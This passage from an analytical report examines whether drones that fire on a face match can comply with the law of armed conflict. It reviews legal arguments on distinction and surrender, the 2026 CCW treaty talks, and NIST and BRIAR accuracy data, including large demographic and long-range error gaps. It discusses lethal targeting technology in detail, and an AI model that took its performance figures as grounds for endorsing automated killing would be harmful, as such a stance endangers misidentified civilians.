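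This argument is strongest when the force has already determined the target's status but can't tell which of two similar men he is. It is much weaker as a general defence of drones that fire on a match, because the lawyers assume that the target is lawful. That leaves only identity to establish, which is what face matchers are for. The comparison with human accuracy is limited in the same way, because it covers only recognition. A soldier looking at the woman in the secluded place might recognise her face less reliably than the software, but could also see that her hands are up.

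The two operations are legally the same only if the unit ignores what it observes. Some units might do so, particularly if they trust the drone and fear losing the target. But those units have failed to carry out a feasible check, and their failure is a poor argument for removing the check altogether.

### Whether an attacker may have to use it

Boothby argues that the duty to verify may require attackers to use available biometrics, not just permit them to. The argument is persuasive when the match serves as a check on an attack that already has other grounds. Suppose an informant has placed the commander in a house, and the force is about to strike a man who has just come out of it. If a drone can photograph his face, a very low match score would give the operator a new reason to wait, so refusing to take the picture would be hard to defend under Article 57.

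A high score might still not be enough to justify an attack without an informant. Errors in software that can only stop a strike mostly make the attacker miss opportunities, whereas a false match that starts a strike kills someone whom nobody suspected before the drone scanned them. A force could therefore have a duty to use the software to stop strikes but no right to use it to start them.

The two uses may be hard to separate in practice, because the same screen shows both high and low scores. An operator who began with a weak tip might let a high score make up for it. Forces could guard against this by requiring the case for the attack to be complete before anyone runs the search.

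Wood's argument that an attacker must sometimes choose a drone over a bomb to spare civilians does not extend this duty. Wood assumes that the force may lawfully carry out the attack and considers which weapon it should use, so the argument can't establish that the man outside the house is the commander.

### Whether critics misread distinction

Wood's main complaint is that critics apply the principle of distinction to weapons, when the duty to distinguish falls on the people who use them. Rifles and artillery shells cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and no treaty requires them to. In Wood's account, even an autonomous weapon does not attack anyone in the legal sense; it executes a process that a person started, so lawyers should judge that person's choice to start it.

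This is a good answer to the objection that face-matching software cannot identify civilians. But it shifts the legal duties from the machine to the force that sends it. Wood would have users ask what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly and whether its failures are likely to harm civilians. Before sending out a drone with a watchlist, a force would need to know how often the software mistakes local people for someone on the list, and what the drone does when a correctly matched person is wounded. If the force doesn't know, Wood's reasoning counts against launching the drone.

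Wood points out that most autonomous weapons in use or development are for destroying equipment. A missile that homes in on a military radar has a distinctive signal to follow, and warships look little like merchant ships. Fighters without uniforms have no such distinguishing feature. Wood accepts that when no fighting is going on, it will probably be practically impossible for either machines or people to tell them from civilians. A watchlist is one way around this, because it lets an attacker use evidence gathered during the fighting to identify a fighter who is later doing nothing suspicious. But the attacker is then relying on that evidence, and the weapon's ability to recognise rifles or uniforms no longer helps much.

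### The case against

Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, separates the ability to observe and recognise things from the ability to exercise judgement based on awareness of the situation. Distinction requires both, and face matching is only a form of recognition. Improving it would not make a system any better at deciding whether a matched person has left an armed group or whether their gesture means surrender.

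Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons would have great, and perhaps insurmountable, difficulty in reliably telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Much of that argument concerns weapons that classify people by appearance or behavior. With a watchlist, people decide in advance who may be targeted, but their decision applies to the person detected only if the match is correct. If the software mistakes a shopkeeper for a listed commander, it also gives him the commander's status, and accurate evidence about the commander is used against him. Evidence that the commander is dangerous may also make the operator less willing to wait for another look.

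Critics and defenders disagree most directly about surrender. Wood notes that the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, so attackers do not have to guess at hidden intentions. Soldiers signal this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, ships by lowering their flags, and aircraft by waggling their wings. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands, and some autonomous systems already have this ability.

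The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Some states, including Canada and the United States, take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while others, including Belgium and France, take it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle may momentarily look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Wounded people may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help.

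Wood's argument is stronger for standard surrender gestures seen clearly and at close range, but the ICRC's is stronger for the wounded, because Article 41 protects people who cannot signal. Wood points out that even a severe wound does not protect someone who can still fight. That makes the machine's task harder, since it would have to tell which badly wounded people can still fight.

Disabled people face some of the same dangers. A man who cannot lift his arms cannot give the usual sign of surrender, and a deaf woman may not respond to a shouted warning. If a drone can mistake a mop for a rifle, as the one in Wood's example does, it might also mistake a crutch for one. The effect on face recognition is less clear. Burns or bandages would probably make the software miss a person more often than match him to a stranger, so the danger is greater when the software is used to identify people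 who should be spared. Gait matching is also less reliable after a leg injury, which changes how a person walks. Developers would have to include disabled and injured people in their tests to learn how large these effects are.

The ICRC also objects to the delay between an autonomous weapon's launch and its strike. It wants such weapons used only against targets whose legal classification will probably not change in that time. A warship remains a military objective throughout a missile's flight, but a fighter can become protected within seconds. For a drone with a watchlist, an up-to-date list and a short flight would remove most of the risk that a targeted commander has left the armed group, since that is unlikely to happen during a twenty-minute flight. These measures would do little about surrender or injury, which could happen just before the drone fires.

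The law also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a force releasing a swarm of such drones that could not recognise surrender or incapacity should expect many of the strikes to hit people who were already out of the fight, and that this could violate the rule, depending on the circumstances.

For these reasons the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its model is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. States adopted that ban after long experience of the harm the mines did to civilians. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can set off a mine, whereas a face-matching drone ignores almost everyone it scans. It fits better when a listed person has been wounded, because neither a mine nor a drone that checks only faces can spare him.

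Some lawyers reject the human-centred assumption behind much of this criticism. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) disputes the claim that killing is acceptable only if the person doing it risks sacrifice and suffers psychologically. Heller also disputes the claim that machines will never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. The ICRC's complaint about surrender requires neither claim, only the prediction that machines will miss signs of surrender or incapacity that a person in the same position would notice.

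### Where the treaty talks stand

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

By July 2026 a group of government experts had a draft set of elements for possible rules. The draft included testing in realistic and varied conditions, and it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It gave no special protection to people as targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected to this and to the removal of an earlier provision that would have limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. It still called the draft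 a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". A stored face template would seem to fit that description, so the ban would cover the lawyers' second operation, in which the drone acts alone. It would not clearly cover the first, in which a drone reports a match and a commander orders the shot. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, and it deals separately with software that only advises people. A force could comply with the ban by adding an operator to press a button, even if the operator never questioned a match.

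The definition might also cause disputes over drones sent after one named person. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous just because it locks on to a target chosen beforehand, and a manufacturer could argue that a drone carrying a single face template does no more than that. But locking on normally means following a particular object that somebody has already picked out. With only a template, the software still has to identify the target among the people in view, and it can pick the wrong person.

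The Convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to open negotiations, which Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

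Løvold (2026) gives a more detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger result. By this account, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia weakened the text over several days, and supporters of a treaty made concessions to secure their agreement. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three neither remained. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

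The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, no treaty deals specifically with weapons that attack people on a face match, and the general rules on distinction and precautions continue to apply. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but neither the United States nor Russia joined the resulting ban, and they might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

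### What measurement could settle

Some of this dispute is about facts. Testers can measure whether the software can tell the right person from his relatives and neighbours in drone images, and whether a soldier who reviews the software's matches catches its mistakes or just approves them.

A force could also measure the quality of its watchlist, though less directly. It could give a second team of analysts the evidence for a random sample of 100 entries, without the original conclusions, and ask which people have a fighting role. If the teams disagreed about 12 people, one team must be wrong in each case, so they would have made at least 12 mistakes between them, or an average of six each. The true figure could be much higher, because both teams might believe the same dishonest informant. Investigations would help to find such cases, but only after a strike had killed someone.

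Testers could stage surrenders with volunteers and count how many a system recognises. They would need to include people in poor light, people partly hidden behind walls and people who can't raise both arms. The test could show whether Wood is right about the standard gestures. It couldn't settle what a white flag means while states disagree about it, because the testers would have no agreed answer to mark the system against. A good result also couldn't cover every way a wounded person might behave.

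States and courts have to decide whether a group's bookkeeper is a lawful target and whether the law requires a human decision at the moment of attack, because no test can settle either question. The ICRC would still object to software selecting people as targets even if the false match rate were zero, since its concerns are partly ethical and partly about changes in a person's status that a face match cannot detect.

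The lawyers who defend face matching have tied their position more closely to evidence. They see little need for a human check when the images are good and the software is better than people at matching faces. But they describe today's systems as less than reliable in the field. Their reasoning implies that a person should still check the match there before anyone fires, at least until the software outperforms people in those conditions too.

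## Accuracy on good photographs and how it differs between groups of people

The best public evidence on how accurately software matches faces comes from NIST's ongoing tests, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Most of its photographs show people who cooperated with being photographed, so the results are close to the best a force could expect from the same software in the field.

### How NIST runs the tests

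Participation is voluntary and free. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs it does not release, so nobody can train software on the test images. By October 2026 the verification results covered 451 developers, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies. To enter the watchlist test, a developer must first show high accuracy in verification (NIST, 2019).

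The photographs come from police and immigration files. The mugshots are good frontal pictures of more than a million American adults. Visa photographs are also good, with about 69 pixels between the eyes. Officers take border photographs in a hurry, pointing a webcam at each traveller. The light behind the traveller is sometimes too strong, some heads are turned, and there are on average 38 pixels between the eyes. Kiosk photographs are harder still to match, because no officer supervises the camera. Many show heads tilted well downwards, and some cut off part of the face.

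NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm because developers use different scoring scales. It finds the threshold at which a chosen share of comparisons between different people, such as one in a million, come out as matches, and then reports the miss rate at that threshold.

NIST sets no pass mark, and Grother (2026) stresses in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, that the tests are not a certification. A company can truthfully advertise that NIST has tested its software even if the software came last. The entries are also prototypes, so a force may buy a different version from the one tested. It may also buy a product that its maker never entered.

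### The best results in 2026

The table gives the verification results that Neurotechnology took from NIST's site on 19 October 2026. The medians cover one algorithm per developer.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
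| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border with kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best software misses one true pair in 500 with mugshots and one in 30 with kiosk pictures at the same false match rate, even though the travellers at the kiosks were also cooperating. Worse pictures also widen the gap between developers. The median developer misses about twice as many pairs as the best one on mugshots, but about 17 times as many on border photographs.

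An army that bought its matcher ten years ago can't rely on this year's results, because old software can do much worse than any of these figures. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave it a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach, so no sensible threshold would have produced a match. This is only one pair, but Grother's chart of one company's entries from 2017 to 2026 also shows large and lasting improvement.

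NIST reports watchlist searches separately. In July 2024, one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including one against 12 million people, and in searches of visa portraits for travellers photographed at the border. It said it had cut its errors in the border searches by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement does not give the error rates.

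A force's list might hold 500 names rather than 12 million. The nearest equivalent in NIST's work is an earlier simulation of flight boarding, with 420 passengers on each flight. NIST found that, among passengers who were in the database, the most accurate algorithm recognised at least 99.87% and missed nobody on 428 of 567 flights.

A search can also rank the right person first but give the match a weak score. In 2019, NIST found that this often happened in at least 5% of images, and a person had to decide because the scores could not separate true matches from false ones. Software has improved since then, but a force that acted only on strong scores would have to count such searches as misses.

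### Why the software misses people

Misses depend heavily on photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples of how the camera creates differences between groups. Photographs taken with too little light lose detail in dark skin, and those taken with too much lose it in fair skin. A camera not adjusted for height captures very tall and very short people from an unusual angle, which lowers their scores.

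Grother says that face recognition works within a "capture envelope", with the head turned or tipped no more than about 5 degrees from straight ahead. A picture taken by a drone from 30 degrees above a man would be far outside it. The best software now tolerates much larger angles. Grother put a portrait from 2004 among photographs of 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it using other pictures of the same face, most taken years later. The algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score even when searching with a full profile. They still failed on a few pictures, including one for which a single algorithm ranked the portrait 15th. The experiment involved one person, so it shows what is possible but gives no error rate.

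Other tests have found differences by skin tone. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 study, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which 99% of 158 systems gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants. In a 2025 study at the same site, some systems built on older, non-proprietary methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people in certain tests. Software can't match a face it hasn't detected. This failure would prevent a dark-skinned shopkeeper from being mistaken for someone on a list of people to attack, but it would also prevent a dark-skinned nurse from being recognized as someone on a list of people to spare.

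Accuracy also depends on how old the person was when the stored photograph was taken. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searching a database of 1.6 million travellers, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was ten years old and showed them in their early teens. Some other algorithms did much better. A force that photographs boys at a checkpoint may have trouble recognising them once they are grown men. Grother also lists injury, which is common in war, among the remaining causes of error.

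### Why false matches differ between groups

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is the main historical study of group differences. It tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, which NIST drew from American mugshots, immigration applications, visa files and border crossings. Most algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others.

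NIST's current guide says the same of today's leading algorithms in general. Groups differ much more in their false match rates than in their miss rates. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, with some exceptions.

These differences appear even in well-lit frontal portraits, because an algorithm may score strangers from one group as more alike than strangers from another. Suppose similarity scores between strangers in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.60 is then four standard deviations above the average, and about one pair in 32,000 exceeds it. If group B has the same spread but an average of 0.25, the threshold is three and a half standard deviations above the average, and about one pair in 4,300 exceeds it, making false matches about seven times as common as in group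 A.

NIST traces such shifts to training. If a developer's training pictures include few people from a group, the network has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. Developers may also not have trained the network to equalise false match rates across groups. In the invented example, raising the threshold to 0.65 would lower group B's false match rate to one in 32,000, but it would also reject more true matches.

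Critics have faulted NIST for testing on pictures that are too good to represent real use. NIST concedes that it lacks images with every kind of defect, but replies that high false match rates occur even with good pictures. That is right about the gaps between groups, but a force can't infer from it what rate to expect outdoors, because poor pictures can produce additional false matches. Grother shows that false match rates rise as the head turns, and that very small images can give high scores to pairs of strangers. According to NIST, poor quality may widen or narrow the gaps between groups depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully measured the effect.

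### How large the gaps are now

NIST's verification table divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, and then measures how often the algorithm wrongly matches two different people from the same group. For each algorithm, the table lists the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them.

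At that setting, for example, one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics wrongly matched photographs of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

NIST also measures group differences in watchlist searches. Its database holds border photographs of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the database falsely return a match, and then searches for people from the other groups with the same threshold.

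The raw false alert rates partly reflect how many people from each group are in the database. With one algorithm, about one search in 16 of East Asian women returned a wrong entry, against about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men, an 80-fold gap. But the database holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 17,188 Eastern European men, so each woman had more than five times as many chances to resemble someone of her own group. Dividing each false alert rate by the number of entries from that group gives what NIST calls an implied false match rate, which differs about 15-fold between the two groups.

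NIST's guide uses implied rates to compare a strong algorithm with a weak one. With the strong algorithm, West African women had about 4 times the false match rate of Eastern European women. With the weak one, they had about 60 times the rate of Eastern European women and 125 times that of Eastern European men.

*Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, a 2022 NIST report, proposes ways to condense such results. One measure divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups each have one false match per 100,000 comparisons and a fifth has 100, the geometric mean is the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5, so the measure is about 40. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. These numbers help a buyer compare algorithms, but a force operating among the fifth group needs to know that group's own rate, which is one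 in 1,000.

Accounts of progress differ because they describe different algorithms. The Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026) warns that face recognition fails disproportionately for women and people of colour, which could lead to violations of the law of armed conflict. Biometric Update's *Biometrics in warfare, surveillance raise new oversight challenges* adds that the most accurate algorithms show very small differences between groups in NIST's latest tests. An earlier Biometric Update article, *Cherry picking old stats undermines US border biometrics criticism*, reported that most algorithms in NIST's 2022 results still made more errors with darker-skinned people, but some showed little or no difference.

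IDEMIA Public Security also says it is in the top tier for fairness in false alerts, but gives no figure. A fourfold gap is much smaller than a 125-fold one, but if a force accepted one false match in 40,000 based on tests with Eastern European women, it would get one in 10,000 with West African women.

### Why an overall rate misleads in war

The false match rate of one in a million in NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs is based on pairs of people of the same sex, but those people were born in more than 100 countries and range from children to the old, so many of the pairs look nothing alike. A force's watchlist, by contrast, may consist almost entirely of men between 18 and 45 from one region, and many of the people in front of the force's cameras will be men of the same age from the same place.

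Suppose, as a simplification, that a test covers 50 groups of equal size and that false matches occur only within groups. Two random strangers belong to the same group about once in 50 times, so the false match rate within each group must be about 50 times the overall rate. In reality the difference is smaller, because people in neighbouring age ranges and regions also resemble each other.

Grother's talk includes a chart of false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 by country of birth, again for the Innovatrics algorithm and the one-in-33,000 threshold. Converted from logarithms, some of its figures are:

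| Men compared | Approximate false match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ukrainian with Ukrainian | 1 in 26,000 |
| Russian with Ukrainian | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 49,000 |
| Iraqi with Iraqi | 1 in 6,000 |
| Iraqi with Ukrainian | 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 210,000 |
| Ghanaian with Ghanaian | 1 in 1,550 |

(The ranges reflect which of the two men was the enrolled one.)

An Iraqi passer-by is about 25 to 35 times as likely to be falsely matched to an Iraqi on the list as to a Ukrainian. The false match rate between two Iraqis is more than five times the nominal rate of one in 33,000. If a supplier tested this algorithm on Ukrainian men and an army then used it in Ghana with the same threshold, false matches per comparison would be about 17 times as common as the supplier had found. The algorithm falsely matches Ukrainians with Russians at roughly half to three quarters of the rate at which it falsely matches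 Ukrainians with each other. In a war between those two countries, Ukrainian civilians would therefore be only somewhat less likely to be mistaken for someone on a list of Russian officers than for someone on a list of Ukrainians.

These figures describe one algorithm, and others distribute their errors differently. Country of birth is also a crude substitute for ancestry. NIST's guide notes that Nigeria alone includes Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, whom NIST's records don't distinguish. The rate may be higher than the national figure in a valley where families have intermarried for generations. NIST's watchlist results by region of birth also don't cover every place where a force might fight, since they include Afghanistan and Pakistan but no country in the Arab world.

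The within-group effect also determines which civilians are in danger. Software rarely matches a woman or an old man to a 30-year-old male fighter, so most false matches will be to local men of about the same age. These are the men an operator has the least reason to doubt are fighters. The man by the car may be a shopkeeper, but the operator couldn't tell from his age and sex that the match is wrong.

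NIST advises owners to test software on the people it will search, and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false alert rate. A force that knows it will operate in one district could set its threshold using local men alone, whereas an airport needs one threshold for travellers from everywhere. The force would first need a large set of photographs of local men whose identities it was sure of, and it would miss more of the people on its list.

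Some search software makes such planning harder because it adjusts each score according to the other faces in the database. This can even out the false alert rates of different groups. But the effect may change when the force adds or removes faces, so NIST recommends testing the search itself rather than predicting its errors from single comparisons.

### Twins, brothers and sisters

Close relatives are an extreme case of the within-group problem, and ordinary tests include few of them. NIST (2022) therefore ran a separate test of whether algorithms could tell twins apart, using photographs from immigration files and from Twins Days, an annual gathering of twins in Ohio. Photographs of identical twins can get similarity scores as high as those for two photographs of one person. Fraternal twins are easier to tell apart, particularly when one is male and the other female.

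According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin, compared with 0.5% in West Africa and 0.3% in East Asia. At those rates, a watchlist of 500 people would include between one and four with an identical twin. The twin might be a civilian living in the same town. Fraternal twins make up another 2.4% of people in the United States and 2.8% in West Africa, and a little over half of fraternal pairs are of the same sex.

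Other siblings are far more common than twins, but there is less evidence about them. Grother names twins and siblings as one reason why some wrong entries score as highly as right ones in searches of 12 million mugshots. Another is clerical error, where the same person appears under two names and a correct match counts as a mistake. Apple puts the chance that a stranger could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that the chance is higher for twins and siblings who look like the owner. Neither source gives an error rate for siblings.

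The false match rate for fraternal twins is a rough guide to the rate for other siblings, because fraternal twins are no more closely related. Ordinary brothers differ in age, so they should usually be somewhat easier to tell apart than twins. But the risk of mistaking a commander's brother or cousin for him depends on the false match rate for close male relatives, which could be many times the rate for unrelated men of the same age and country.

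Grother lists twins and siblings among the few cases in which people may still do better than software, if the images are good enough. A careful examiner can rule out a match by finding one small feature that appears in only one of the two pictures.

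## Accuracy at a distance, from the air and in bad conditions

A drone films a person from above and at a distance, and that person has not posed for the camera. Both may be moving, and the person might be wearing a scarf. Software can recognise some people in images like these, but it misses many more than it does with mugshots. Researchers know much less about how often it matches the wrong person.

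### What spoils the picture

A distant face covers few pixels. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Gorgon Stare, a camera system that the Pentagon flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. From 7 kilometres up, it could watch an area 10 kilometres across, but each pixel covered about 15 centimetres, so a human face would fill roughly one pixel. An analyst could use such a camera to follow a figure across a city, but no software could identify a face from one pixel.

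A drone can get more pixels by flying closer, but unless it also descends, it sees the face from a steeper angle. To view a level face within the 5-degree tilt of Grother's "capture envelope", a camera 100 metres above it would have to be more than 1,100 metres away. At 170 metres, the angle is 30 degrees, and a brow or a cap may hide part of the face. Recognition software is also trained on few such views. Zhang and Günther (2024) note in *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?* that developers mainly use web pictures of celebrities, which rarely show a face from above.

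A longer lens also gives more pixels, but the air between the camera and the face still distorts the image. Pockets of warm and cool air, which engineers call turbulence, bend light by different amounts and make a distant face shimmer and blur. Movement of the drone or the person blurs the image further, and the drone usually compresses its video to send it by radio, which discards fine detail. Nguyen and colleagues also list fog, haze, rain and uneven light. Dust has much the same effect as haze. At night, an infrared camera can show that someone is there, but the force may have only ordinary photographs to compare with the infrared image.

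Scarves, helmets and bandages cover part of the face. Injury and ageing change the face itself, so even a perfect camera would record someone who no longer looks like the stored photograph.

It is hard to tell by eye which pictures are usable. *TransFIRA+* (2026) notes that many frames in one long-range collection look badly degraded but remain recognisable to modern software. A force would have to test which pictures its own software can use.

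### Whether poor pictures cause misses or false matches

Poor pictures clearly cause misses. The evidence on false matches is mixed.

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) shrank some mugshots of Black men until about 5 pixels separated the eyes. They then searched for these men in databases of 2,500 to about 13,000 people. With a match threshold set using good pictures, the software found fewer than 2% of the men who were in the database and falsely matched very few of those who were not.

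Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found a similar pattern with computer-generated faces. False matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, and misses increased as blur or low resolution worsened. The highest false match rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. But low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false matches, and a drone's camera will often face haze and glare. The experiment used one algorithm and a database of only 167 invented faces, so its rates do not apply to a real watchlist.

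However, *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), which tests how well people match low-resolution faces, cites earlier findings that heavy blur and very low resolution can increase false alerts. This fits Grother's result for very small images. One possible explanation is that some networks give all very poor pictures similar templates, because there is little besides the poor quality to encode. A blurred picture of a stranger would then resemble any blurred picture on the watchlist. Grother advises keeping such pictures out of the software.

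A strict threshold therefore protects strangers only in some conditions. It may also be hard to keep, because an operator whose system finds 2% of its targets will want to lower it. Pangelinan and colleagues tested the best case for doing so by choosing a new threshold for each level of picture quality, which nobody could do in the field because it requires knowing the right answers. Even then, with the worst pictures, the software named the wrong man in 16% to 34% of the cases where it correctly reported that a man was in the database.

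Their alternative was to run ten matchers and accept a result only if all ten put the same person first. On the worst pictures, this found 28% to 46% of the enrolled men and almost always named them correctly. It also wrongly matched about 2% to 3% of the men who weren't enrolled, and 6% to 8% of them on good pictures. The ten matchers had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their starting values, so they probably made many of the same mistakes about lookalikes. An operator shouldn't treat their agreement as ten independent identifications.

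### The BRIAR programme

Much of the public evidence on recognition at long range comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, established in 2021. AFCEA, a defence communications association, describes BRIAR as a four-year effort to support missions such as counterterrorism, border security and military force protection. AFCEA does not list choosing targets for attack among those missions.

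*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the government's test team collected the data. Each volunteer came for one day. Indoors, the team photographed and filmed them from many angles to build the database. Outdoors, it filmed them standing, walking along set paths and wandering about, in whatever weather there was. Some cameras stood 100 to 1,000 metres away and others flew on drones. The volunteers changed clothes between recordings so that software couldn't recognise them by what they wore.

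By 2025, the test set contained 424 people for the software to find and 675 others who appeared only in the database. The wider collection included views from up to 50 degrees above and from drones flying at up to 400 metres.

These conditions are much closer to the field than NIST's mugshots, but in some ways they still make recognition easier than it would be in the field. Nobody aged, lost weight or injured a leg between enrolment and the test. The volunteers had no reason to hide. The database also held an average of about 90 photographs and 11 videos of each person, whereas a force may have one old picture of a commander.

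### FarSight's results

FarSight is a system that a team from several American universities built for BRIAR. It finds and follows people in a video, repairs some of the distortion in their faces, and compares face, gait and body shape separately. It then combines the three scores, giving the face less weight when the picture of it is poor. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, report these results for difficult videos in which the face was visible and the head at least 20 pixels high:

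| What FarSight compared | Verification: true matches found at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | Watchlist search: listed people missed at a false alert rate of 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 66.4% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 83.1% |
| All three | 83.1% | 44.9% |

Even with all three traits, FarSight missed one person in six when it compared them with their own record, and nearly half when it searched a database for them. The rates differ so much partly because the search had a stricter limit on false matches. Each database held about 880 people, so a limit of one false alert per 100 searches allowed only about one false match per 88,000 comparisons.

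FarSight's threshold was 0.79 for verification and 1.16 for watchlist searches. If the 0.81 on the operator's screen had been a FarSight score, it would have counted as a match in a check for one named man but not in a search of the whole list.

Gait recognition is good at narrowing a search but poor at identifying a specific person. It put the right person among the top 20 in 93.2% of searches, but it missed three quarters of listed people when the system had to name someone and keep false alerts to 1%. An analyst could use a shortlist of 20 to decide where to look next, but appearing on that shortlist can't justify a strike on someone.

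Liu and colleagues also tested FarSight on videos in which the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. Using face, gait and body shape together, it found 65.0% of true matches in verification but missed 69.3% of listed people in searches. Gait and body shape help when a man has turned away, but a force would first need film of him walking, which it is less likely to have than a photograph. BRIAR's one-day recordings also provide little evidence of how a heavy load or an injury would affect the result.

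Software that repairs the effects of turbulence raised the share of true matches found by face only slightly, from 62.9% to 64.1% on an earlier version of the test. Liu and colleagues warn that such software can invent facial features, so they trained theirs together with the recognition software to discourage this. An operator may also trust a repaired image too much because it looks sharper.

FarSight's first version, presented in 2024, found 48.7% of true matches using all three traits. A year later, the software found 83.1%. The technology is improving quickly, so the 2025 figures may understate what the best software can do now.

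### NIST's tests on video

NIST ran its own Face in Video Evaluation in 2024, with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) gives its purpose as finding out which algorithms work best on video and whether any are good enough for particular uses. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best results with those from 2015 on the same footage:

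| Footage | False matches allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boarding gate | 1 in 18 minutes | 9% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 200 in 133 hours | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 10 in 48 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 10 in 10 hours | 26% | 1% |
| Television journalism | 100 in 12 hours | 62% | 20% |

People walking past fixed cameras are therefore no longer especially hard to recognise. Faces in the journalism footage are still difficult because heads are often turned far to one side and the stored pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions. A force that took its watchlist photographs from the internet would have the same problem with its stored pictures.

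The evaluation also included new long-range footage of cooperative people, filmed through a long lens. The algorithms searched a database of 48,000 people, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches produced false alerts. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. Results varied widely between algorithms.

Liu and colleagues report separate NIST results for BRIAR's difficult videos, from what they call the 2025 evaluation. With one frontal photograph of each person in the database and the false alert rate again set at 1%, FarSight missed 32% of listed people. Another BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The database contained only about 560 people.

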